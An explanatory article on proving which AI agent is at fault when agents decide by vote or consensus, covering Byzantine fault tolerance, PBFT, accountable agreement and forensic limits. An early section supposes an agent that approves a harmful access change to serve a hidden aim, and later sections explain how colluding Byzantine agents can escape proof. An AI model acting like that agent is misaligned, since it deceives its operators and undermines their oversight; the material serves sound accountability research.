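# Identifying the Faulty Agent When AI Agents Decide by Vote or Consensus

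## Joint decisions, faulty agents and what counts as proof

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines it as an autonomous system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state between turns, carries out plans, and changes things by calling software tools or messaging other agents. Because a single agent can make mistakes or an attacker can take it over, some systems have a group of agents make important decisions by vote or by a consensus protocol (a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages until all the agents agree). When such a decision goes wrong, someone has to work out which agent was at fault, and may have to prove it to a customer, an insurer or a court that trusts none of the agents. Computer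 scientists have studied a version of this problem in groups of ordinary computers since the early 1980s.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, review changes to a company's production system, the live software its customers use. Each change needs three approvals. One request would give write access to the system to a deployment account that could previously only read data. All four agents examine the request under the same policy. A, B and C approve it and D rejects it, so the change goes through. It proves harmful because the new permission crosses a boundary the company had set around the system's controls. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) begins from nearly the same case.

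A, B and C may be to blame because they approved, but their three approvals alone do not prove that anyone broke a rule. Blaming them as a group also ignores that each could have gone wrong in a quite different way.

### How a group of agents reaches a decision

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines the consensus problem. Each participant starts with its own value, here "approve" or "reject". All participants that work correctly must decide on the same value, and if all participants started with the same value, that value must be the decision. An agent that follows the protocol is called *honest*, and one that may depart from it in any way, through error or intent, is called *Byzantine*.

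Each agent uses a private key to add a digital signature to its vote. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key. Three matching votes out of four make a *quorum*, the number needed for a decision, and the signed votes together form a *certificate*. The program that applies the change can check the three signatures itself, so it need not follow the discussion or trust whoever delivers the result. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) requires a certificate to be enough for a client who was offline during the voting.

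A protocol has *safety* if honest agents never decide differently, and *liveness* if they all eventually decide. This meaning of safety is much narrower than the everyday one. In the example, safety held throughout despite the harm, because all four agents can agree that the change passed with three votes.

On a *synchronous* network, every message arrives within a known time, so an agent whose vote hasn't arrived by then is faulty. Dwork and colleagues wanted a weaker and more realistic assumption, which they called *partial synchrony*. In its usual version, messages may arrive late or never until the global stabilization time, a moment that no participant knows. After that, they arrive within a known bound. Dwork and colleagues chose not to treat a late message as its sender's fault, because if the time limit is too short, every participant soon counts as faulty.

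Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) presents a protocol for such conditions, PBFT, which relies on timing assumptions for liveness but not for safety. PBFT runs in numbered rounds ("views"), each with one agent as leader. The leader proposes a decision, and the other agents check it and sign a first vote for it. An honest agent backs only one proposal per round. An agent that has seen three agents, including the leader, back the same proposal signs a second vote. An agent that holds three matching second votes decides.

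The first of the two votes keeps two rival proposals from both succeeding in one round. The second protects a decision when the leader changes. By the time any agent decides, enough agents have recorded that the proposal won its first vote, so a later leader cannot push through a different one. Tendermint, a later protocol that runs many blockchains, does this with a *lock*. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of Tendermint, explain that an agent that has cast its second vote for a proposal sticks to that proposal in later rounds, unless it sees a quorum of first votes for another one from a round at least as recent as its lock.

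### Why it takes four agents to tolerate one

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, while some of them are traitors. With three generals, one traitor and unsigned messages, no solution exists. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports that he was ordered to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which of the two is the traitor. More generally, when messages are unsigned, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

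Signatures help the generals a great deal, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. If every message also arrives, and the generals can detect a missing one, the loyal ones can agree no matter how many traitors there are. But this result leans on the reliable network. Under partial synchrony the old threshold comes back, with or without signatures. Dwork and colleagues proved it by comparing three runs of a supposed protocol. For three agents, of which the protocol claims to tolerate one Byzantine, the runs are these:

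- C is down, and all start with "approve". A and B cannot wait for C, which may never answer, so they decide without it, and they approve.
- A is down, and all start with "reject". By the same reasoning B and C reject.
- All three are running. A starts with "approve" and C with "reject", and B is Byzantine. B sends A what it would have sent in the run where C was down, and sends C what it would have sent in the run where A was down. The network holds up every message between A and C until both have decided. A approves and C rejects.

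So one Byzantine agent has caused two honest agents to reach different decisions. B signed both versions with its own key, so it forged nothing. Once the delayed messages arrive, A and C can compare what B sent them. This comparison comes too late to prevent the disagreement, but it may expose B. The same argument works with a group of up to t agents in place of each single agent, which rules out every protocol with n ≤ 3t, where n is the number of agents and t is the number of Byzantine agents the protocol should tolerate.

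This attack fails with four agents, as a counting argument from Castro and Liskov shows. An agent cannot wait for all n answers, because t of the agents may be Byzantine and silent, so it has to act on n − t. But the silent agents may be honest and slow, in which case t of the answers received could come from Byzantine agents, leaving n − 2t honest ones. The honest answers must outnumber the Byzantine ones, so n − 2t > t, or n > 3t. The smallest n is therefore 3t + 1, which is four agents for t = 1.

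Requiring three of the four agents to agree prevents contradictory certificates in the same round if at most one agent is Byzantine. Any two groups of three share at least two members (3 + 3 − 4 = 2), so at least one shared member is honest, and an honest agent does not vote for both "approve" and "reject" in the same round. For larger groups, a quorum is 2t + 1 out of 3t + 1 agents, and any two quorums share at least t + 1 agents.

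Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, distinguish t, the number of faults a protocol is designed to tolerate, from f, the number of agents that are actually Byzantine. The distinction matters because t is a design choice and nobody can observe f directly. If two of the four agents are Byzantine, both may be in the overlap and sign both ways, so that one honest agent receives a certificate for "approve" and the other a certificate for "reject". More generally, Civit, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, state that outside synchronous networks, no protocol designed for t faults can guarantee agreement once f reaches n − 2t, which is two in the four-agent case.

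### Three meanings of "faulty"

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the change was a good idea. Lamport and colleagues wanted to keep a few traitors from steering the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they found "bad plan" hard to define and did not try. They argued that under majority voting a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice deserves to be called bad. This argument assumes that loyal generals mostly judge well. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary replicated software. Castro and Liskov require every copy of a service to be deterministic, so copies that follow the algorithm compute the same result from the same state. But an AI agent can follow every rule of the voting protocol and still misread the request.

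"Faulty" can then mean that the agent broke the protocol, judged wrongly, or pursued aims its operators did not intend. Suppose the three approvals came about as follows.

Agent A misread the access policy and judged the change harmless. It voted once, on time, with a valid signature, and it was trying to do the job its operators gave it. Its only failing was the wrong judgement, which He and Yu call an *epistemic fault*.

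Agent B judged the request correctly and signed a rejection, which reached only D. A restart then wiped B's record of that vote, and a bug made it sign an approval in the same round. Signing two conflicting statements where the protocol allows only one is *equivocation*, so B is Byzantine even though its judgement was correct and it had no improper aim.

Agent C also worked out that the change was harmful. It approved the change because the wider permission would later serve an aim its operators never intended it to have. C is *misaligned*, although it followed the protocol and assessed the change accurately.

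Each agent shows one of the three failings without the other two, so no failing implies another. They can occur together, as when a misaligned agent equivocates to get its way. A's vote and C's vote should worry an investigator because they look the same from outside, each being one valid signature on the same approval. He and Yu define an epistemic fault by the incorrect endorsement, whatever the reason for it, so C's vote would also count as one under their definition.

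deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, take a simpler line and treat unreliable, corrupt and malicious AI modules alike as Byzantine. Four modules with three approvals then tolerate one bad module of any kind. As cautious bookkeeping this is sound, and He and Yu grant as much, but it protects the group only while no more than t agents go wrong at once. In the example three did. Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently, and advised operators to run different code, operating systems and administrators to make that true. Agents that share a language model or a prompt can easily make the same mistake together, so the number of separate agents says little about how many will be wrong at once.

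### From tolerating a fault to proving one

A group can *tolerate* a fault without knowing which agent committed it. If only B had misbehaved and the others had judged well, the group would have rejected the change and could have kept working without ever learning that B was faulty.

*Suspecting* an agent means deciding to stop waiting for it. In PBFT, if a leader fails to pass on a request, the other agents eventually suspect it, and once enough of them do, they move to the next leader. A mistaken suspicion does little harm, because the replaced leader stays in the group. Castro and Liskov criticised two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for expelling machines that were marked as faulty. An attacker could get honest machines expelled by delaying them, which is generally easier than breaking into a machine.

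Suspicion can be much firmer on a synchronous network. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues note in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that participants on such a network can expose any faulty participant that fails to respond. In *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026), honest agents accuse only agents that failed to send a vote every honest agent sends, so their accusations are always accurate. Accusers sign their accusations, but a signature shows an outsider only who made the accusation, because a Byzantine agent can sign a false one and a missing vote leaves nothing to inspect.

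*Inferring* a likely culprit means reasoning from the available records to the best explanation. An engineer might read A's log, find the misread policy and conclude that A's error let the change through. Researchers call this *failure attribution* when the task is to name the agent and the step that caused a failure. Inference can find faults that break no rule, but it can be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt suggest a supervisor that flags or restarts a module that deviates from the consensus too often. If the four agents kept splitting as they did here, that supervisor would flag D, the only agent that was right and behaved properly.

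*Proving* culpability is far more demanding. It must be impossible to produce a proof against an honest agent, and an outsider must be able to check the proof. To protect honest agents, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define a set of messages as a proof of an agent's guilt if there is no possible execution of the protocol in which that agent is honest and honest agents receive those messages. Sheng and colleagues require the proof to convince any party, inside or outside the system, without any assumption about how many agents are honest.

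The case against B counts as proof. The certificate contains B's signed approval, and D's *transcript*, the record of messages it has received, contains B's signed rejection for the same round. The outsider checks both signatures against B's public key and looks up the rule that allows one vote per round. The outsider doesn't need to trust D, because D could not have forged B's signature. If the agents had instead authenticated their messages with secrets shared between pairs of agents, as one variant of PBFT sometimes does, the transcript would not prove B's fault to the outsider. D would have been sure that B sent the rejection, but the outsider could not tell whether D had made it up.

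No such proof exists against A or C. An honest agent that misjudged the request would have sent the same messages, so by Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's definition those messages cannot prove either of them guilty.

The proof against B shows only that B's key signed two conflicting votes. It doesn't show whether the cause was a bug, a stolen key or a hidden aim. (Castro and Liskov count a machine as non-faulty only if no attacker can forge its signature, so a machine whose key is stolen is faulty by definition.) The proof also doesn't depend on the damage, so it would be just as strong if the change had been harmless.

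Theorems can establish what any protocol can and cannot prove, given exact assumptions about the network, the signatures and the number of Byzantine agents. The best known concern *accountable agreement*, consensus that also yields proofs of culpability when honest agents decide differently. The honest agents in the example did not decide differently. Prototypes can show that agents can keep the necessary records, and how much overhead this adds. Experiments with language models measure how often such agents reach agreement or break a protocol in the settings tested. Benchmarks of failure attribution measure how often a human or machine investigator names the right agent in cases where the answer is already known. Deployed systems provide cases involving real money and real damage, but these are few, and outside the clearest breaches of protocol there is seldom an independent record of who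 was at fault.

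## Theorems on proving who caused a disagreement

With enough Byzantine agents, no protocol on a partially synchronous network can rule out a disagreement in which one honest agent decides "approve" and another decides "reject". Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli therefore designed *Polygraph* to ensure that such a disagreement exposes the agents that caused it.

*Accountable agreement* adds a checking procedure to ordinary consensus. Let t be the largest whole number below n/3. If at most t of the n agents are Byzantine, all honest agents must decide, and must decide the same value. The checking procedure takes one agent's records and returns a list of guilty agents, with a proof against each. If two honest agents ever decide differently, then from some later moment on, every honest agent that runs the procedure on its own records must get a list of at least t + 1 agents. The procedure must never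 name an honest agent, even if Byzantine agents made up the records, except with the negligible probability that someone forges a signature.

A protocol can't be expected to identify more than t + 1 Byzantine agents, because about a third of the agents can cause a disagreement on their own, and any other Byzantine agents can stay silent and leave no evidence.

### Counting the agents that signed both ways

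The same counting argument that makes quorums safe also identifies the faulty agents. Two quorums of q agents each, drawn from n agents, contain 2q signatures in total, so at least 2q − n agents must have signed in both. With n = 3t + 1 and q = 2t + 1, the overlap is at least (4t + 2) − (3t + 1) = t + 1.

Suppose the company runs seven agents, numbered 1 to 7, so that t = 2 and a quorum is five. Agents 1 to 5 sign a certificate for "approve", and agents 3 to 7 sign a certificate for "reject" in the same round. Agents 3, 4 and 5 signed both. Any two quorums share at least this many agents, since 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. An honest agent signs at most one of the two certificates, so all three broke the protocol, and each agent's two signatures prove that it did.

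The overlap can miss some culprits. If agent 6 was also Byzantine but signed only "reject", its signature looks just like that of the honest agent 7.

A group can identify more faulty agents after a disagreement by requiring larger quorums. If a protocol waits for n − t votes, any two quorums share at least n − 2t agents. *As easy as ABC*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, states the guarantee in this general form. If seven agents used a protocol designed for t = 1, with quorums of six, a disagreement would require at least five Byzantine agents and would expose at least five. Liveness would be weaker, because two silent agents could block every decision.

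### What this means for a lone culprit

If f is at most t, honest agents never disagree, so accountable agreement does not guarantee proof against any agent. The guarantee therefore does not cover a single Byzantine agent in a group of four, or one or two in a group of seven. The theorems also do not guarantee proof in the case of the harmful permission change, because nobody disagreed about the result.

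An investigator may still catch a lone agent that equivocates openly, as agent B did in that case, but only if somebody has kept both of its signed votes. *As easy as ABC*, by Civit and colleagues, adds a voting step to existing protocols in which an honest agent stores only votes for the value it holds itself. If a lone agent sends a vote for the other value, the honest agents ignore it, and the protocol as written keeps no record of it. The construction in *Crime and Punishment*, also by Civit and colleagues, is better at catching such an agent because an honest agent reports a culprit as soon as it sees two different messages from that agent with the same sequence number, whether or not anyone has disagreed.

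When a disagreement occurs, there is guaranteed to be evidence against at least two culprits among four agents, or three among seven. The evidence against each culprit is of the same kind, so it doesn't show which of them planned the attack.

### Why the proof comes after the decision

Ideally, an agent could check its records just before deciding, find the culprits and hold back. Civit and colleagues show in *Polygraph* that no protocol can guarantee this. They call a checking procedure *swift* if, when one honest agent has decided "approve" and another is one step away from deciding "reject", the second agent's records already expose at least one Byzantine agent. No protocol that solves consensus for f below n/3 has a swift procedure once f exceeds t.

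*As easy as ABC* explains why, using the same kind of split as the proof by Dwork and colleagues. Agents 3, 4 and 5 are Byzantine, and the network delays all messages between agents 1 and 2 on one side and agents 6 and 7 on the other. The Byzantine agents support "approve" in their messages to 1 and 2 and "reject" in their messages to 6 and 7, each time acting as if they had heard nothing from the other side. Both sides reach a quorum of five and decide.

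When agent 7 decides, its records are identical to those it would have if all seven agents were honest, agents 3 to 7 had favoured "reject" from the start, and agents 1 and 2 had a slow connection. Any proof agent 7 could extract from these records would convict an honest agent in that case, so it has no proof. It also cannot wait for agents 1 and 2, because they may be permanently offline.

Nobody can prove a fault until evidence from one side reaches the other, and under partial synchrony, there is no deadline for that. If the company's software applies a change as soon as it receives a valid certificate, the change can take effect before anyone can prove a fault.

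### When the two decisions fall in different rounds

So far, both certificates came from the same round. But an honest agent may vote "approve" in one round and "reject" in a later one if the protocol's rules justify the change, so two decision certificates from different rounds can share honest signers. Sheng and colleagues analyze this case for a version of PBFT in which agents sign every message.

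As in Tendermint, an agent in this version locks on a proposal before signing a second vote for it. When the round ends, each agent sends the next leader a signed statement of its latest lock. The leader collects 2t + 1 of these statements into a *status certificate* and must propose the value with the most recent lock among them. If none of the statements contains a lock, the leader may propose its own value. The other agents check the status certificate and then vote for the proposal, even if they hold a different lock.

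With at most t Byzantine agents, this protects an earlier decision. At least t + 1 honest agents hold a lock on the decided value, and any 2t + 1 statements must include one from among them. With t + 1 Byzantine agents the protection can fail. In the following case, modelled on an example from Sheng and colleagues, agents 3, 4 and 5 out of seven are Byzantine:

- **Round 1.** Agents 1 to 5 lock on "approve" and sign second votes for it. Agent 1 receives the full certificate and decides "approve". The network delays everything sent to agents 6 and 7, so they hold no lock.
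- **Round 2.** The leader is agent 6, which is honest. The statements from agents 1 and 2 arrive too late. Agents 6 and 7 truthfully report that they hold no lock, and agents 3, 4 and 5 falsely report the same. Agent 6 has its five statements and proposes "reject". Agents 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 cast first votes for the proposal and lock on it, but the round ends before anyone decides.
- **Round 3.** A new leader receives statements from the same five agents, all reporting a lock on "reject", and proposes "reject" again. These five agents sign both votes, and agent 7 decides "reject".

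An investigator who blames the agents that signed both decision certificates gets the wrong answer. Agents 1 to 5 signed the certificate for "approve", and agents 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 signed the one for "reject", so agents 2, 3 and 4 signed both. Agent 2 is honest and changed its vote because the status certificate in round 2 allowed it to. Agent 5 lied, but it signed only the "approve" certificate.

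The right comparison is between the "approve" certificate and the status certificate from round 2. Agents 1 to 5 signed second votes for "approve", which an honest agent does only after locking on it. Agents 3 to 7 then signed statements that they held no lock. Agents 3, 4 and 5 signed both, and they are exactly the agents that lied. The overlap is again 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents, but this time each one signed two statements that no honest agent could have signed together.

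The investigator must use the status certificate from the first round in which agents locked on a different value after the decision. An investigator who used the certificate from round 3 for the comparison would falsely accuse agent 2, because by then that agent truthfully reports a lock on "reject". The investigator can tell from a certificate's contents whether it is suitable, because a suitable certificate contains no locks from after the round of the first decision.

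The status certificate may also contain two equally recent locks on different values. Each lock is based on a quorum of first votes from the same earlier round, so at least t + 1 agents must have cast first votes for both values. The investigator can convict them by comparing the two sets of votes.

The investigator therefore needs both the certificate for the earlier decision and the leader's proposal with its status certificate attached. Every honest agent that voted for the proposal has a copy. If at most 2t agents are Byzantine, they cannot form a quorum of 2t + 1 by themselves, so at least one honest agent must have voted for the proposal. If 2t + 1 agents are Byzantine, they can hold the crucial vote among themselves and show the honest agents only the final certificates. Sheng and colleagues prove that nobody can then guarantee identifying even one Byzantine agent, despite having the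 transcripts of all the honest agents.

### Measuring how much a protocol can prove

To compare protocols, Sheng and colleagues define *(m, k, d) forensic support*. A protocol has this support if, whenever two honest agents decide differently and f is greater than t but no greater than m, an outsider can use the transcripts of k honest agents to prove the guilt of at least d Byzantine agents. A higher m means that the outsider can prove guilt even when more agents are Byzantine, and a lower k means that the outsider needs transcripts from fewer honest agents.

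Their positive results, for n = 3t + 1, are as follows. The last column gives m, k and d for seven agents.

| Protocol | Support | m | k | d | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with all messages signed | Strong | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 4, 1, 3 |
| HotStuff, with a round number in each vote | Strong | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 4, 1, 3 |
| VABA | Strong | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 4, 1, 3 |
| HotStuff, with a hash in each vote | Medium | 2t | t + 1 | t + 1 | 4, 3, 3 |
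| LibraBFT | Strong | n − 2 | 1 | t + 1 | 5, 1, 3 |

When k = 1, the investigator asks all the honest agents and needs to keep one suitable reply. The reply from any given honest agent may not be suitable.

HotStuff, a later protocol, needs less communication to change leaders. Its leader sends only the most recent quorum of first votes it knows of, instead of a full status certificate. An honest agent votes against its own lock only if this quorum comes from a later round than the lock. After a disagreement, the investigator finds the agents that voted for the first conflicting proposal and compares them with the signers of the earlier decision. Agents in both groups voted "reject" while locked on "approve", although the leader had shown them only an older quorum.

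To prove this, the investigator must show how old that quorum was. If each vote includes the quorum's round number, the votes alone are enough. If each vote includes only a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the quorum, the investigator must also find the proposal that matches it. One honest agent may have the votes and another the proposal, so in the worst case the investigator needs transcripts from t + 1 honest agents. A third version includes neither in the vote and has almost no forensic support.

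All three versions have the same safety and liveness when f is at most t, so a company could pick the least traceable one and not notice until after a disagreement.

Compressed signatures cause a similar problem. HotStuff can combine the votes of a quorum into one *threshold signature*, which shows that enough agents signed but not which ones. Sheng and colleagues replace it with a combined signature that lists the signers, and accept that this may increase the amount of data sent.

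Sheng and colleagues also found that an investigator could blame an honest agent under HotStuff's original voting rule. That rule lets an agent vote for a proposal that matches its lock even if the leader attaches an outdated quorum. Suppose an honest agent helps to decide "approve" in round 5 and properly moves its lock to "reject" in round 6. In round 7 it votes for "reject" again, on a proposal whose quorum dates from round 4. An investigator who compares only rounds 5 and 7 would wrongly conclude that the agent gave up its lock on "approve" for an older quorum. The original rule preserves safety and liveness, but Sheng and colleagues had to tighten it so that an honest agent refuses any proposal whose quorum is older than its lock.

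VABA is designed for networks with no limit on message delays. Every agent leads its own HotStuff-like vote, and a random draw then selects which vote counts. The investigator must also check the draw, but otherwise proceeds as in HotStuff.

LibraBFT is the version of HotStuff used by Diem, a cryptocurrency that Facebook backed. Its votes refer to a whole block of transactions, which contains the earlier quorum, and an agent must have the block to vote or decide. Any honest agent that has decided can therefore supply the chain of blocks containing the evidence. This is why the support holds with up to n − 2 Byzantine agents, the largest number that leaves two honest agents to disagree.

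### Is PBFT accountable?

A theorem in *Polygraph* seems to contradict this table. It states that PBFT, HotStuff and Tendermint are not accountable, even with a natural repair in which each message about a new round carries the signed messages from fewer than t earlier rounds.

Civit and colleagues start from the kind of lie told in round 2 above, where Byzantine agents hid their locks. The status certificate contains the evidence of this lie. If the leaders of the next several rounds are also Byzantine and withhold that evidence, the history attached when the second honest agent decides no longer reaches back to the lie. Even if the two honest agents that disagree then compare everything they have, two different sets of culprits would explain it equally well. The second agent couldn't have waited for more evidence before deciding, because the silent leaders might have been down.

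A long enough history would solve the problem, but Civit and colleagues estimate that the agents would have to exchange at least on the order of κ²n⁵ bits, where κ is the security parameter of the signature scheme. *Polygraph* needs on the order of κn⁴ bits.

Sheng and colleagues replied that this definition of accountability is "rather narrow", because it requires the two agents that disagree to identify the culprits themselves. Forensic support lets any honest agent supply the evidence. Suppose agent 7 had missed the proposal in round 2 and agent 5 had voted in its place. Agents 1 and 7, which disagree, would then have no proof between them, but agents 2 and 6 would still have the status certificate, which an investigator could request.

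Both theorems can be true because they assume different things about who collects the evidence and how many agents are Byzantine. *Polygraph* must deliver the proof to every honest agent through the protocol itself, for any f. Forensic support relies on an investigator who notices the conflict and questions all the agents, and in PBFT it works only up to f = 2t. Forensic support is probably enough for an insurer who can demand every agent's logs, provided the honest agents have kept theirs. It is not enough for a group whose few honest members must find the culprits without outside help.

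Later work by some of the same researchers treats this as a matter of degree. *As easy as ABC*, by Civit and colleagues, lists the PBFT and HotStuff variants from Sheng and colleagues as accountable for up to 2n/3 Byzantine agents. In *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, Civit and colleagues call accountability the stronger property, because every honest agent gets the proof without combining pieces held by others.

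### How Polygraph keeps the evidence together

*Polygraph* avoids the search for an old status certificate by having agents justify their values as they go. It builds on DBFT, an earlier protocol that doesn't depend on one leader's proposal. The basic form of Polygraph decides between two values.

In each round, agents first broadcast the value they currently favour. They then sign and broadcast an *echo* of what they have received. An agent that carries a value into the next round must attach a *ledger* of n − t signed echoes that contain only this value. Apart from an exception at the start, honest agents discard any value that arrives without a valid ledger. An agent that decides sends everyone a certificate, also made of n − t signed echoes.

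Agents may decide "approve" only in odd rounds and "reject" only in even rounds. An agent that still has both values open at the end of a round adopts the one the round allows. So "reject" can survive an odd round only if some agent can show n − t echoes from that round that contain only "reject".

Suppose agent 1 decides "approve" in round 5, and agent 7 decides "reject" later. "Reject" can get past round 5 only with a ledger of five echoes from that round, and an agent that uses "reject" in round 6 passes on a copy of this ledger. Agent 1's certificate contains five echoes for "approve" from the same round. Comparing the two sets of echoes exposes at least three agents, by the same count as for a single round. The evidence is in messages that agent 7 received in rounds 6 and 7, however late it decides.

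The ledgers take up a lot of space. Each can contain on the order of n signatures, and the agents exchange on the order of n³ messages, so the total is on the order of κn⁴ bits. The two-value version of DBFT without accountability needs on the order of n³ bits.

### Which faults a disagreement must leave behind

*Polygraph* is a single protocol, while *Crime and Punishment*, by Civit and colleagues, studies what holds for every protocol on a network without firm time limits. It distinguishes two ways an agent can send a message that an honest agent would not. One is equivocation, broadly defined as making two statements that no honest agent could make together. The other is an *evasion fault*, sending a message without having received what would justify it. For example, an agent in PBFT commits an evasion fault if it signs a second vote without having seen a quorum of first votes.

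The first theorem is that every sound accusation must rest on one of these faults. If agent 1 accuses agent 3 without having found either, there is a possible run in which agent 3 is honest and agent 1 sees exactly the same messages. In that run, agent 3 sends everything it sent in the original run, plus whatever else an honest agent would have sent, and the network delays the additional messages. Agent 1 would then accuse an honest agent. An agent's silence is therefore never enough to prove it faulty on such a network.

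The second theorem guarantees that whenever a protocol designed to tolerate t faults violates safety, at least t + 1 agents have committed equivocation or evasion faults. If only t agents had committed such faults, the same construction could recast all the others as honest agents with slow connections. The protocol would then have failed with only t Byzantine agents, which its design rules out.

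An evasion fault is hard to prove because the proof depends on which messages the agent had received. If agent 4 claims that its vote answered a message from agent 3, an investigator needs to see that message. Agent 3's message may depend on one from agent 2, so agents would have to pass along ever longer chains of signed messages.

### Making existing protocols accountable

Civit and colleagues make evasion faults harmless in *Crime and Punishment* with a construction that wraps around almost any protocol. Each agent sends every message to the whole group through a *secure broadcast*, in which agents pass on what they receive so that all honest agents get the same messages in the same order from each sender. The sender includes the messages it has received since its last message. Every other agent replays the sender's steps and ignores the message unless an honest agent would have sent it.

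An evasion fault never affects an honest agent. Byzantine agents can still break safety by equivocating, but then two different messages with the same sequence number prove their fault. This proof works even if nearly all the agents are Byzantine. But the replay checks only whether the protocol permitted a message. The replay takes an agent's own verdict on a request as an input, and the protocol accepts either verdict.

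The construction multiplies a protocol's communication by up to n², or by n if the protocol already sends every message to everyone.

*As easy as ABC* offers a much cheaper method for consensus. Civit and colleagues leave the existing protocol untouched and add a final vote, which they call an *accountable confirmer*:

1. The agents run the original protocol, and each reaches a provisional decision.
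2. Each agent signs its provisional decision and sends it to all the others.
3. An agent that has n − t matching signatures makes its decision final.

Two conflicting final decisions now require two sets of n − t signatures from the same vote, so at least n − 2t agents must have signed for both decisions, however the original protocol failed. The confirmer doesn't show how the provisional decisions came to differ or force the Byzantine agents to expose themselves. If the four honest agents out of seven split two against two and the Byzantine agents then fall silent, neither side gets five signatures. The group then reaches no final decision, so there is no final disagreement and no proof.

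To reduce communication, the agents normally exchange only short certificates with a threshold signature. If two of these certificates conflict, the agents send out the full lists of ordinary signatures. Only the ordinary signatures count as proof, because more than t Byzantine agents may be able to forge an honest agent's share of a threshold signature, but not its ordinary signature.

In normal operation, the confirmer adds two rounds of communication, with total communication on the order of n². After a disagreement, the honest agents send on the order of n³ messages as evidence, and Civit and colleagues prove that no accountable protocol can do better in the worst case. In the split with agents 1 and 2 on one side and agents 6 and 7 on the other, agent 6 may be able to hear only from agent 1. Agent 1 must then send agent 6 enough signed messages to convict t + 1 culprits. Agent 1 may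 have to do the same for every agent on the other side, and so may every other agent on its own side. The numbers of signed messages per recipient, recipients, and senders each grow in proportion to n, so the total grows with n³.

The confirmer works only when all honest agents must produce the same output, as in a vote on one request. The more resource-intensive construction from *Crime and Punishment* also works when honest agents are allowed to give different answers.

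*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* reduces communication further. Civit and colleagues have a random committee, with an expected size of λ, sign the confirmation in place of the whole group. Each agent draws a lot that others can verify. A second component spreads the resulting certificates without requiring every agent to message every other. The added communication grows more slowly than n². The construction adds one round before a decision. Honest agents detect a disagreement after two more rounds, or after a number of rounds that grows with log n if they want to send less.

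| Construction | What it makes accountable | Communication when f is at most t | Byzantine agents it can cope with when proving a fault | Agents exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Polygraph* | One protocol, based on DBFT | n⁴, against n³ for two-value DBFT | Any number | t + 1 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | Almost any protocol | Multiplied by up to n² | Any number | t + 1 |
| *As easy as ABC* | Consensus and other tasks with one common output | Adds n² | Any number | n − 2t |
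| *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement* | Consensus and other tasks with one common output | Adds less than n² | All but a fixed share of the group | About λ/3 |

The committee version has weaker guarantees in return. It exposes about a third of a committee, while the other constructions expose a third of the whole group. It allows slightly fewer than n/3 Byzantine agents in normal operation, and its guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty. It also assumes that an attacker cannot take over an agent while a message to that agent is in transit. The same technique reduces the factor by which the construction from *Crime and Punishment* multiplies communication, so that the factor grows more slowly than n².

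These savings matter for networks with very many agents. A random committee has to be fairly large to make an unlucky draw very unlikely, so a company with seven agents would do better to have all of them sign.

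## Theorems on faults that cannot be traced to an agent

An investigator can use signed votes to identify at least t + 1 faulty agents after a disagreement, but only if the protocol makes agents sign and keep the right messages. Otherwise, Byzantine agents may leave no usable evidence against themselves. Researchers usually prove this by describing two possible histories of the same group in which different agents are at fault but the investigator's records are identical. The investigator must reach the same verdict in both, so a verdict against an agent that is at fault in only one history is wrong in the other.

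An investigator can prove that an agent is Byzantine only if it is Byzantine in every history that fits the records. If two of these histories have no Byzantine agent in common, the investigator cannot prove that any particular agent is Byzantine.

### PBFT without signatures on votes

One variant of PBFT authenticates votes with message authentication codes instead of signatures. Each code is computed from a secret shared by two agents, so the recipient of a vote could have forged it. Sheng and colleagues prove that when more than t agents are Byzantine, this variant cannot guarantee proof against a single one of them, even if the investigator has every honest agent's records.

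The argument divides the 3t + 1 agents into three groups of t agents, called P, Q and R, and a single agent x. With seven agents, P is agents 1 and 2, x is agent 3, R is agents 4 and 5, and Q is agents 6 and 7. A quorum is five votes. Agents 1, 2 and 3 tell an outside client that the group approved a request, and they show "approve" votes from agents 1 to 5. Agents 4, 5 and 6 tell the client that the group rejected it, and they show "reject" votes from agents 3 to 7. The client would normally trust three matching reports, since the protocol assumes at most two Byzantine agents.

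Two histories fit these records:

- Agents 1, 2 and 3 are Byzantine. Agent 4, an honest leader, proposed "reject", and agents 3 to 7 voted for it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 then invented a proposal for "approve" and made up votes for it from agents 4 and 5. Agent 3 now denies that it voted for "reject".
- Agents 4, 5 and 6 are Byzantine. Agent 4 proposed "approve" to some agents, and agents 1 to 5 really did vote for it. It proposed "reject" to others, but only agents 4 to 7 voted for that. Agents 4, 5 and 6 made up the missing fifth vote in agent 3's name.

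The codes can't show which history happened, because an "approve" vote with agent 4's code could have come from agent 4 or from agent 1, which knows the same secret. No agent is faulty in both histories, so the investigator can't convict anyone. Signed votes would rule out the first history, because agents 1, 2 and 3 could not have forged the signatures of agents 4 and 5.

In both histories, all the honest agents that decide reach the same decision, and all the contrary reports come from Byzantine agents. Without signatures, a coalition of Byzantine agents can therefore fake a disagreement among honest agents and make the honest agents appear to be at fault.

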